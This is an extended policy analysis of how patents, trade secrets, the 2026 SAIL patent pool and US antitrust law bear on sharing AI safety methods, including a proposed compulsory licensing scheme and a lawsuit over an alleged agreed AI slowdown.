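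AI developers had faced patent suits before these. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists an October 2025 suit by an individual against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, although Brittain wrote that the Tennessee case was thought to be the first patent suit against Anthropic. In January 2026, a company called MITII sued OpenAI over four patents. According to PatSnap, the court dismissed the case 119 days later and barred MITII from bringing it again. Such a dismissal can follow either a settlement or a defeat.

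None of the plaintiffs makes a leading AI model, whereas Wright-Martin and Curtiss both built aircraft in 1917. This difference matters because an owner with no competing product has little use for a cross-licence, and a government can't offer it the kind of manufacturing contracts that helped to win over Wright-Martin.

The leading developers sue one another, but the known cases are not about patents. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing OpenAI under competition law, and OpenAI (2026) has accused xAI in that case of systematically destroying documents. Companies that fight this hard would presumably use a strong patent against each other if they had one. But they may be afraid to start, since a rival with its own patents could countersue.

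### What makes these patents weak or strong

A company accused of infringing a software patent in the United States usually argues first that the invention was not eligible for a patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because somebody carries it out on an ordinary computer. A judge first asks whether the claim is about an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive.

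In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule television broadcasts and live events. It ruled that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent. A claim on training an ordinary model to recognise dangerous requests would probably fail for the same reason.

The patent office has become more open to AI patents. In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the office's director considered a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on a new task without making it worse at earlier ones. The panel found the invention eligible for a patent because it improved how the model itself worked, and the office later made the decision a precedent.

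A better way of training a model on human feedback could qualify on the same reasoning. So we can expect the patent office to grant more patents on training methods, including some that matter for safety. But courts do not have to follow the office's view, and may throw out some of these patents years later. Until then, developers will have to decide whether to pay for a license, change their methods or risk being sued.

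Many Worlds expects OpenAI to challenge the eligibility of its patent claims. Its complaint argues that the claims are not abstract and that, even if they are, they combine several steps in an inventive way. IPWatchdog considers such a challenge "virtually guaranteed."

The other common way to challenge a patent is to cite prior art. Flinn's earliest application dates from August 2015, nearly two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. So the transformer paper can't invalidate Flinn's patents. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described an attention mechanism for translation in September 2014. Flinn will need to show that its claims go beyond that work and still cover what Claude and ChatGPT do. Interpreting the claims more broadly makes them more likely to cover something that already existed.

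A company can raise prior art in court or ask the patent office to cancel the claims. The office requires less proof than a court does, but it can refuse to hear a challenge, and in 2025 it began refusing many more. This helps patent owners, because a defendant may then have to persuade a jury that the government should never have granted the patent.

If a patent survives, the owner still has to get an injunction to stop anyone from using the invention. Before *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006, American courts granted one almost automatically to an owner who won. Now the owner must show that it has suffered harm that money cannot repair, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. An owner that makes no product has difficulty showing such harm, because it only stood to receive money from the patent. In 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office argued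 in a Texas case that such owners can also suffer irreparable harm, which may be a sign that the rules will become less strict.

For now, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that lost a patent suit would most likely pay for past infringement, then pay a royalty and keep using the technology. That could be expensive without creating a deadlock. A suit between two leading developers would carry a greater risk of deadlock, because a company that loses customers to a rival can more easily show harm that money won't repair. The Wright Company brought this kind of suit against Curtiss, but the leading AI developers seem to have avoided it so far.

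European courts are more willing to stop infringement. The Unified Patent Court normally grants an injunction to a patent owner who wins. The defendants in the KeeeX case may argue that the public needs protection from faked images, particularly during elections, but ip fray notes that public-interest arguments have had little success there.

Even a successful defence against a patent suit can cost millions of dollars, so a small safety organisation might give up a method after one threatening letter, while a large company can afford to wait for a court to decide. American universities have little special protection. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that research which furthers a university's ordinary business can infringe a patent, even if the university makes no profit from it. If patents are already discouraging safety work, they are probably doing so at small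 organisations and universities, where it would attract little attention.

### Methods that companies keep secret

A developer that does not patent a method can publish it or keep it secret. OpenAI published its method for training models with human feedback, and anyone can now use the basic method without a licence. It keeps many of its other training methods secret.

PatentVest suggests that OpenAI patents the inventions competitors can see and keeps the rest secret. A competitor can try a new writing tool in ChatGPT and copy it the next day, so OpenAI needs a patent to protect it. OpenAI filed for a patent on one such tool, Canvas, three days before releasing it. But competitors can't see how OpenAI trained the model. To patent the training method, OpenAI would have to publish it, and would then have trouble finding out whether anyone was using it.

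Most safety methods are hidden from users. Users of a chatbot can see that it refuses to help with a weapon, but not which examples taught it to refuse. They also can't see what the developer's evaluations found before release, or how its staff looked for signs of deception inside the model. Companies are therefore likely to keep their best unpublished safety methods secret rather than patent them, and a patent pool would not give other companies access to those methods.

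A secret is less of an obstacle than a patent in one way, because a developer that independently discovers the same method can use it without a licence. Secrecy therefore can't create a deadlock in which nobody may use a method, but it can waste a lot of effort. If five developers each spend $10 million finding the same way to catch a deceptive model, they spend $50 million in total, when one of them could have spent $10 million and shared the result. A sixth developer that can't afford the research goes without the method, as it would if a patent holder refused it a licence.

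Staff who change jobs spread some of this knowledge, and companies try to limit that spread. In September 2025 xAI filed another suit against OpenAI, in California, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets.

A licence would not solve this problem even for a patented method. Suppose OpenAI got its patent on the content filter and licensed it to a smaller developer. The developer could write its own training loop from the patent's description, but it would still need thousands of reliably labelled examples of hateful, sexual and violent text, and people who knew from experience which borderline cases cause trouble. The licence alone would not entitle it to OpenAI's examples, code or weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained filter.

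A government could try to make AI developers share technical data as well as patents, as the car makers agreed to do in 1955, although it might have to pay the developers for secrets they already hold. But sharing can make a safety method less effective, because anyone with a copy of a misuse filter can try different wordings in private until a dangerous request gets through.

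## The AI patent pool of 2026 and the limits competition law sets on sharing

In April 2026 a group of companies began sharing patents on AI models, although no government had threatened to take the patents. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced on 8 April that its founders were Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech. The payments company Block and the design software company Figma also joined at the start. eBay and TD Bank Group observe board meetings, and the usual count of nine members includes them.

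SAIL's founders wanted to avoid patent disputes, not to make AI safer, but the pool probably covers some safety methods. Competition law is unlikely to stop other developers from joining. It does limit what else rivals can agree to do in the name of safety.

### What members get

A SAIL member pays $25,000 a year and can then use the other members' patents on foundation models without paying royalties. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes the licence as worldwide and non-exclusive, with a lower fee for smaller companies. Members cannot sublicense or transfer it. A safety charity that works with Microsoft therefore couldn't rely on Microsoft's membership to use IBM's patents, and would have to join SAIL.

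An outside firm, Jamster Capital, runs SAIL. Its managing director, Linda Biel, told Scherer that SAIL was modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to use their patents against the Linux operating system and related software. Biel's main argument for SAIL was that members could spend money on research instead of lawsuits.

SAIL's announcement predicts that some AI patents will inevitably end up with companies that make money by enforcing them. The pool offers some protection, because a buyer of a patent normally has to honour licences that the previous owner granted. If IBM sold a shared patent to such a company, Anthropic could probably keep using it. But SAIL can't license patents that its members never owned. The University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic about three months after the launch.

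### Which safety methods SAIL covers

Members share only "covered technologies", the subject of section 6.5 of the membership agreement. According to Scherer, they can use one another's patents for foundation models and enabling software, including for training. The licence excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field.

Safety methods would probably divide like this:

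| Method | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Training a general model to refuse dangerous requests | Training a version that only gives medical advice |
| Misuse filters | A filter that runs alongside the model for every customer | A filter built into one bank's chatbot |
| Interpretability tools | Software that looks for signs of deception inside a model | A chip that records a model's activity |
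| Evaluations | Testing a general model for dangerous abilities | Testing a recruitment tool for bias |
| Watermarking | Biasing the model's choice of words | An app that checks whether a text has the watermark |

Training is the clearest case. Interpretability tools and evaluations are less certain, because a developer can build and run a model without them, so a patent owner could argue that they don't "enable" the model.

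Excluding applications could also cause trouble. Anthropic sells other companies access to its models and also offers its own chatbot. The same patented filter might be covered when it is used in the model access but not when it is used in the chatbot. A developer that wanted to be safe from a patent suit would need permission for both uses.

SAIL's licence isn't limited to safety, so SAIL doesn't have to check what a training run is for. But owners have to give up any commercial advantage their patents gave them over other members.

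### What the 33,000 figure counts

According to SAIL's announcement, its members had "acquired and filed" over 33,000 patent families since 2019. The members will license their patents on foundation models, but the announcement doesn't suggest that all 33,000 families are about foundation models. Later accounts differ. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* referred to 33,000 patents rather than patent families, and Scherer described them as patents on foundational AI. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk mention a reported total of more than 20,000 patents.

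Since one family can include patents in several countries, 33,000 families should contain more than 33,000 patents, unless many of the applications failed.

LexisNexis figures reported by Scherer show that most of the 33,000 families can't be about foundation models. IBM holds 60.2% of the members' qualifying patents, which would be almost 20,000 families if all 33,000 qualified. But those patents are 4.3% of IBM's collection, so IBM would have to own about 460,000 families in total. On the same assumption, Anthropic would have to own about 240 families, but it has around 17.

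The earlier estimate of about 2,300 families, which starts from Anthropic's 17, is probably much closer to the number of inventions SAIL's members share. But rounding alone could put the total between about 2,000 and 2,800.

### SAIL and the 1917 agreement

The aircraft manufacturers' agreement had to pay two owners whose patents everyone needed. SAIL has no such owners, or at least none that insisted on payment:

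| Term | Aircraft agreement, 1917 | SAIL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to a member | $1,000 to join and $200 per aircraft | $25,000 a year, however much it uses the patents |
| Payment to owners | Up to $2 million each for Wright-Martin and Curtiss, and occasional awards to others | None |
| Scope | Aircraft and fittings, but not engines | Foundation models and enabling software, but not hardware or applications |
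| Who can join | Any reputable manufacturer with government aircraft work | Any company that accepts the terms, unless it is on certain US government restricted lists |
| Outsiders | Members could sue them | No licence, so members can sue them |

The aircraft makers' $1,000 would be roughly $25,000 today, but they paid it only once. SAIL's fee is still tiny for a company that spends billions on computers. It also doesn't rise when a member trains another model, so it doesn't discourage members from using the shared inventions.

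SAIL's announcement does not mention future patents or what happens when a member leaves. Both were important in the 1917 pool, where aircraft manufacturers had to share whatever they patented later and, if they left, could not withdraw the patents they had already shared.

SAIL would soon become less useful if it covered only patents that members owned when they joined. AI patent filings have grown more than twentyfold in ten years, according to the announcement, so a member's newest patents could again block everyone else. But if members had to share all their future patents for free, they might do less research, as the Justice Department argued about the aircraft makers in 1972.

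The rules on leaving matter for the same reason. Suppose a member uses IBM's training method in a model that costs $1 billion to build. If IBM could end the licence by leaving SAIL, it could demand a large payment when the member had most to lose. A licence that survives IBM's departure would prevent this hold-up.

### Why IBM joined and others did not

IBM appears to have made a bad bargain. It supplies 60.2% of the qualifying patents to eight other companies and can use the remaining 39.8% in return. If each patent were worth the same to every company that could use it, IBM would receive only about 8% of what it gave. In Bittlingmayer's example of free exchange between aircraft makers, a company needed to receive at least 60% of what it gave. Under the same equal-value assumption, Anthropic would receive about 40 times what it gave.

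The most likely explanation is that IBM did not expect to earn much from these patents. To make money from them, it would have had to sue companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which could have countersued with their own patents. IBM also kept the other 96% of its collection out of the pool, and it does not compete with Anthropic to build the strongest models. This fits the other evidence that the leading companies are not being held back by one another's patents.

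Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had not joined the pool when it launched and did not respond to Scherer's questions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to Scherer that several top companies preferred proprietary tools because their businesses were doing well. Daniel Castro, of another think tank, thought membership could "snowball". Each new member brings its own patents, which makes joining more attractive to the next company.

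This had not happened by late May, when *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) reported that SAIL was still seeking members. There appear to be no public reports of a company joining since. Biel has not ruled out Chinese members but is wary of companies with a history of ignoring patents.

OpenAI has made a separate promise. In OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), it pledged to use its patents "only defensively". The pledge covers all its patents and costs other companies nothing, but it doesn't protect a company that:

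- threatens or brings a claim or proceeding against OpenAI
- helps someone else to do so
- engages in "activities that harm us or our users"

The first exception isn't limited to patent disputes. xAI has sued OpenAI under competition law, so OpenAI could say that the pledge no longer protects xAI. The last exception is broader still. A researcher who publishes a way around OpenAI's misuse filter may be doing useful safety work, but OpenAI could argue that publishing it harms its users.

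A pledge is also less secure than a licence. A court might hold OpenAI to its promise if another company had relied on it, but a later buyer of the patents could argue that the promise did not bind them. The pledge still helps a small safety organisation, which doesn't have to pay $25,000 or negotiate with anyone.

### When safety work breaks competition law

AI companies can also cooperate on safety without sharing patents, by testing one another's models, reporting accidents or agreeing to delay a release. Some of these agreements could break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".

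*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so a company can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

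Even the rule of reason may not help a company whose only defence is safety. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad. An AI company would do better to argue that joint safety research gives customers a better product.

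Felstead identifies four kinds of agreement that could cause problems under competition law. Two are easy to avoid. Developers can't agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund safety research. They also can't divide the market, for example by leaving business customers to one company and consumers to another.

Sharing information is a harder case, because useful safety work may require it. If Google lets Anthropic test an unreleased model, Anthropic may learn what Google is about to sell and roughly when. The companies can reduce the risk by leaving out prices and release dates, but a tester can still see how good the model is.

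The fourth kind is an agreement to limit output, such as a promise to pause development. Felstead discusses a scheme by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume only once they have met certain safety conditions. The legal risk depends on why the other developers stop:

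| Why developers pause | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have promised one another to pause | High, because a court may treat this as a per se illegal limit on output |
| Each has promised the same independent auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Still significant, but a court may be more willing to weigh the benefits |
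| A law requires them to pause | None |

Most other safety work carries much less legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing, incident reports and the joint development of models for safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that arranges some sharing of safety information. Google, another member, was also outside SAIL at launch, so companies can share safety work without first sharing their patents.

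### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Felstead worries mainly that companies will avoid even lawful cooperation because lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain. He proposes several ways to reassure them.

One option is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $240 million rather than $720 million.

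The act already covers joint testing and research, and licences for the results, so it could probably protect a joint project to develop a misuse filter. But it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a member's products. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. The danger would be hard to define, and a developer that had fallen behind would have an interest in finding one.

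Another proposal, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, would let companies share information and assistance on the risks of advanced AI models without breaking antitrust law. It is modeled on a 2015 law that does the same for information about cyberattacks. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrow bill of this kind, covering threat information, in July 2026.

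The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission could help without a new law. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines offered a safe zone to companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and to joint research that had at least three independent rivals. A project involving all the leading AI developers would probably fail both tests. The agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like the new guidelines to include a safe zone for AI safety.

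Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department can say no, say yes or decline to answer. A favourable reply does not stop it from suing later. The aircraft manufacturers had the attorney general's approval in 1917, and the department still sued them in 1972.

Guidelines and letters can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so only Congress can protect companies from those suits. But companies may not need that protection for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes give them more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

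### The suit over an agreed slowdown

The debate became more urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for leading developers to coordinate limits on how fast AI improves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction, and hope to represent other subscribers across the country.

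Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' statements, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

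The plaintiffs argue that they are paying the same subscription price for a product that will improve more slowly than it would under competition (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They concede that the effect has not yet shown up in the products.

This concession makes damages difficult to prove. The plaintiffs also have to show an agreement. Altman could have written "I agree with Dario" without promising to do anything, and a court needs more than similar behaviour by competitors. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the companies cooperated, but they could have been working on safety tests rather than a slowdown. The case will become much stronger if internal messages show that the companies discussed limits on training or release dates.

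By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. The court had not approved the case as a class action.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

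However, in their complaint, the plaintiffs cite the companies' discussion of an exemption as evidence that they knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. If courts accept such arguments, companies will have a reason to avoid asking in public whether their safety work is legal.

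The companies have found little support for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

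Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown among the leading companies could protect those companies' profits as well as the public. But it applies much less to an exemption for warnings about specific dangers, which could help a new competitor as much as an established one.

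### Licensing patents and agreeing to slow down

Courts are likely to treat a patent licence very differently from an agreement to slow down, even if the companies have the same safety goal. This is because a licence allows a company to do something the patent owner could otherwise have stopped, while an agreement to slow down prevents a company from doing something it would otherwise have done. Judge Real made a similar distinction in the smog lawsuits, where he found nothing illegal in the car makers' patent licence itself.

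If Anthropic and Google license each other's patents on misuse filters, each can use the better filter and release its next model whenever it likes. But they might also agree that neither will release a model until both have installed the filter. If Google needs six months to install it and Anthropic needs one, Anthropic's customers have to wait five extra months. The agreement to wait limits output, even though the licence is no more restrictive than before.

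According to its announcement, SAIL only gives members permission to use patents, and it charges no royalties. Apart from the possible effect on research, the main risk is that its board brings together competitors, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, who should not discuss release dates at its meetings. The companies can manage both risks without an antitrust exemption.

A shared safety test is harder to classify. Suppose five developers agree to check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to release only models that pass. If the check takes three weeks, it could delay every release by that long. The old US guidelines would have let the agencies weigh the benefits if the delay was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. A fixed release date for all five would be difficult to defend on that basis, because each developer could release its model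 after its own check without waiting for the others.

The developers could reduce the risk by designing the test together and then deciding separately what to do with the results. But a developer that expected its rivals to ignore a bad result might ignore its own. The government could prevent this by making the test compulsory, and developers that delayed a release to comply would not be breaking antitrust law.

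## How a compulsory pool for AI safety methods would have to work

A government would need a new law to make private AI developers share patented safety methods, because its existing powers rarely cover a developer's ordinary sales. The law would have to set all the terms that the aircraft manufacturers settled by contract in 1917, and bind patent owners who had not agreed to them.

### The finding that triggers it

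In 1917 Congress let two cabinet secretaries decide which aircraft patents were necessary. The Clean Air Act is a better model, because it allows a forced licence only if the patent is not reasonably available and has no reasonable alternative. For a safety method, officials would have to identify the patent claim, show that developers had no practical way round it, and find a developer that had gone without the method because of the patent.

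No known patent clearly meets that standard today, and few are likely to. In *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents*, a study commissioned by Japan's patent office, Kasap (2026) concludes that probably no patents will become essential to the new AI safety standards. A patent is essential if nobody can comply with the standard without using it. Two phones can exchange a 5G signal only if both use the same method, so a patent on that method blocks everyone. AI safety standards are much looser, and a company that has to reduce bias can choose among several techniques. Kasap's conclusion rests mainly on interviews with two experts, but it fits the lack of known deadlocks.

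Labels that record where an image came from are an exception, because a program that reads a label must use the same format as the program that wrote it. The KeeeX patent therefore looks more threatening than any patent on training or filtering. Officials looking for blocking patents should start with methods that, like these labels, work only if many companies use the same one.

Congress could choose a looser trigger, such as a finding that wider use of a method would make AI safer. Almost any safety method would meet that standard. But if the owner is not stopping anyone from using the method, the government would pay compensation for a forced licence that achieves nothing.

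Officials would also have trouble getting evidence. They would need to ask developers, in confidence, which methods they had dropped because of a patent. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate, since a finding could let them use a rival's invention cheaply.

### Which methods it covers

The aircraft manufacturers could define their pool by physical parts, including wings but excluding engines. Safety methods can't be separated from other training methods this way. Suppose the law covers patents used "mainly for safety", and a company patents a cheaper way to train a model on human feedback. The company would argue that its method mainly makes chatbots more helpful, while its rivals would use the same training run to argue that it mainly teaches chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

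Kasap's proposal for a voluntary pool, called Building Trustworthy AI, shows how broad a definition can be. The pool would collect patents that each serve an aim such as safety, privacy or the reduction of bias. One of Kasap's examples, a system to prevent the misuse of large AI models, belongs in any safety pool. But the examples for particular industries include a system for predicting which employees will take leave.

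Limiting the licence to safety uses would run into the same problem. A more practical law would list particular patent claims and let developers use them for any purpose. The owner would then lose any commercial lead the patent gave it, and the government would have to make sure the owner was compensated for that loss too.

This makes some methods much more expensive to include than others. A filter that attracts business customers is worth a lot to its owner, but rivals already have good reason to pay for a licence or build their own. Forcing the owner to license a watermark that no customer wants would be cheap because the owner would lose little, and developers might well not use the watermark if they had to pay a high royalty. The list should therefore favour methods with little commercial value.

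It should also leave out methods with good substitutes. If two filters work equally well and the owner of one refuses to license it, developers can use the other filter. Kasap thinks substitutes are a particular risk in a safety pool because there are many ways to meet an AI standard. He recommends that independent experts check each patent.

Even a well-chosen list would leave out the general search and attention patents in the 2026 lawsuits, because including them would extend the pool beyond safety methods.

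### Who has to join

In 1917 the two most important patent owners also built aircraft, so a pool of manufacturers could include them. A modern law that applied only to AI developers would miss the universities and non-practising entities that are suing those developers over patents, though the developers are not known to be suing one another.

Those owners would not join a free pool by choice. In Bittlingmayer's analysis of the aircraft agreement, a company prefers free exchange to royalties if

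αV + D < (1 − β)W

Here V is what an owner's patents are worth to others, W is what others' patents are worth to the owner, and D is what the owner loses when rivals use its inventions. The fractions α and β are the shares of V and W that the owner would get if everyone charged royalties. An owner that makes no models has no use for other people's patents and no sales to lose to rivals, so W and D are both zero. The condition becomes αV < 0, which can't be true, so the owner does better outside the pool however small its royalties are.

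Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each own a patent worth $1 million a year to each of the other three. A fifth company, Quarry, makes no models but owns a patent worth $1 million a year to each of the four. As in Bittlingmayer's example, α and β are both 3/8. The annual gains are:

| Arrangement | Each developer | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges royalties | $2.625 million | $1.5 million |
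| The developers share for free, but Quarry charges | $3.375 million | $1.5 million |
| Everyone shares for free | $4 million | $0 |

The developers can reach the outcome in the second row on their own, much as the members of SAIL, the voluntary AI patent pool, have done. The outcome in the third row would require compulsion or payment, because Quarry would lose $1.5 million a year by joining, while the four developers would gain $2.5 million a year between them. If the developers paid Quarry $2 million a year, everyone would be better off.

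So compulsion is most useful against an owner like Quarry. It becomes necessary if Quarry waits until developers have built its invention into their products and then asks for far more than $2.5 million, or if each developer leaves the others to pay.

The government could not make Quarry share for nothing, because the Constitution requires compensation for a forced licence. Developers might accept access to one another's patents as compensation, but Quarry would have to be paid in money. So the law would combine a free pool for developers with paid compulsory licences on patents held by everyone else.

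The law would also have to specify which company in a supply chain needs the licence. In the car industry, Avanci, a pool of patents on mobile connections, licenses only companies that make whole vehicles. Continental, which makes the parts that contain the connection, sued for its own licence and lost. For AI, the simplest rule would be to license the model's developer and let that licence cover its customers, since one developer may supply thousands. But a start-up that downloads a free model and adds its own filter would need a separate licence.

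### What members pay

An aircraft was a natural unit for a fee because it was easy to count, sold for thousands of dollars, and needed the same kind of control system as every other aircraft. An AI model is a poor substitute because one developer may train a single model and sell it to a billion people, while another trains fifty small ones for research. With a fee per model, the second developer would pay fifty times as much.

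The obvious alternatives are a share of revenue, a charge for usage and a flat annual fee. The table compares them for three invented developers:

| Developer | 0.1% of revenue | $20 per million messages | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with $20 billion in revenue and 1 trillion messages a year | $20 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and 10 billion messages a year | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
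| Charity that gives its model away | $0 | Unknown, because other people run the model | $1 million |

The flat fee is the easiest to collect, but it would take 2% of the start-up's revenue and might stop the charity altogether. It resembles the $10,000 minimum that alarmed small aircraft manufacturers in 1916. SAIL avoids most of this problem by keeping its flat fee low, but it doesn't have to pay patent owners.

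Kasap favours charging for actual use. Avanci charges $32 for each 5G car, whether the owner drives it for an hour a day or runs it as a taxi around the clock, and Kasap thinks the fee for the taxi should be higher. Charging for use makes sense for a mobile connection but could be dangerous for a safety method, because a developer that paid for every message it screened could save money by screening fewer.

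If developers owed a share of their revenue whether or not they used a safety method, they would save nothing by dropping it. The 1917 fee worked similarly, since a manufacturer paid $200 per aircraft however many of the pool's patents it used. But revenue from AI is hard to measure when a company such as Google puts AI into products that earn money from advertising. Companies would also have a reason to move revenue out of the category the fee applied to.

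The government could avoid all these problems by paying the patent owners itself. The public would get most of the benefit from a method that customers don't want, which is a good reason to use public money. Officials would still have to decide what each patent was worth. They could cap the total for each owner, as the aircraft pool did, but an owner could ask a court for more.

### Patents that do not exist yet

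A pool limited to existing patents would soon be out of date, and it could miss patents that inventors had already applied for. Flinn, one of the companies suing OpenAI and Anthropic, waited about ten years for its five patents, so a law that limited the pool to patents existing in 2024 would have missed all of them.

Including future patents weakens companies' incentive to develop new methods, which is what worried the Justice Department about the aircraft pool. Suppose a new filter costs $10 million to develop and brings its inventor $4 million a year in extra profit for as long as rivals don't have it. The inventor loses $10 million if it must share the filter immediately for nothing, but makes $2 million if it can keep the filter to itself for three years. A delay would therefore protect research on methods that customers want, but rivals' users would go without the better filter for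 those three years.

A delay before sharing would give companies little reason to develop watermarking, because an inventor gains little from being the only company that watermarks its text. The government would have to pay for the research, offer a prize, or set a legal requirement that developers could not avoid by waiting for others to act first.

Developers could also respond by patenting less. One of Kasap's interviewees suggested that AI companies might stay competitive by keeping their methods in "black boxes". Training methods and evaluations would be easy to keep secret because outsiders can't see them. A compulsory pool that covered future patents would give developers another reason for secrecy, so they might share less than before.

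### Owners abroad

An American law could cover every US patent, including those with foreign owners, but it would not help a developer sued in Europe or China. The KeeeX patent, for example, is European, so Congress could not make its owner license it. The EU's crisis power would probably not apply either.

Kasap reports that China now leads the world in AI patents but still trails the United States and Japan in triadic patent families, which cover inventions patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. Chinese owners may therefore hold fewer important American patents than the worldwide totals suggest. But the law would have to treat them like American owners, because international trade rules limit discrimination against foreign patent owners. If the United States forced licences on foreign owners, other governments could follow its example by forcing licences on American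 companies and describing the methods they wanted as safety methods.

The government would also have to decide whether foreign developers could use the pool. SAIL excludes companies on certain US restricted lists. A pool meant to reduce danger from AI would have a reason to include Chinese developers, because their models could also help somebody make a weapon. But American patents don't stop Chinese developers from using a method in China, so excluding them would mainly affect what they sold in the United States.

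### Who settles disputes

The aircraft manufacturers agreed to send claims for payment to three arbitrators and gave up the right to appeal. An owner forced into a pool would not have agreed to those terms, so it could still ask a court to decide its compensation. Such cases can be slow, and the Autogiro case over helicopter patents took 26 years.

One solution would be to let developers use a listed method immediately while a board sets a provisional royalty, which a court could later correct. This would be better for small owners than the rules on government use, under which an owner normally has to sue to get any money.

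Developers would still need the right to argue that a patent was invalid. Otherwise the pool could pay for patents that should never have been granted. According to Kasap, competition authorities in the United States, Europe and Japan expect pools to allow such challenges. The 1917 law required owners of disputed patents to post a bond, which a large company could afford but a university spin-off might not.

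The board would need people who understand both the inventions and the market for them. Many such people work for AI developers, or did recently. Congress could bar anyone who owns shares in a member company, but that would exclude many of the best-informed candidates.

### What a government can threaten

The 1917 agreement depended on pressure as well as good drafting, and the military was almost the only customer for aircraft. AI developers have a much wider market. According to Sacra, which publishes research for investors, no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%.

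A government can still do a lot of damage as a customer. In July 2025 the US Department of War agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. It later insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic feared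 that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the contract was worth.

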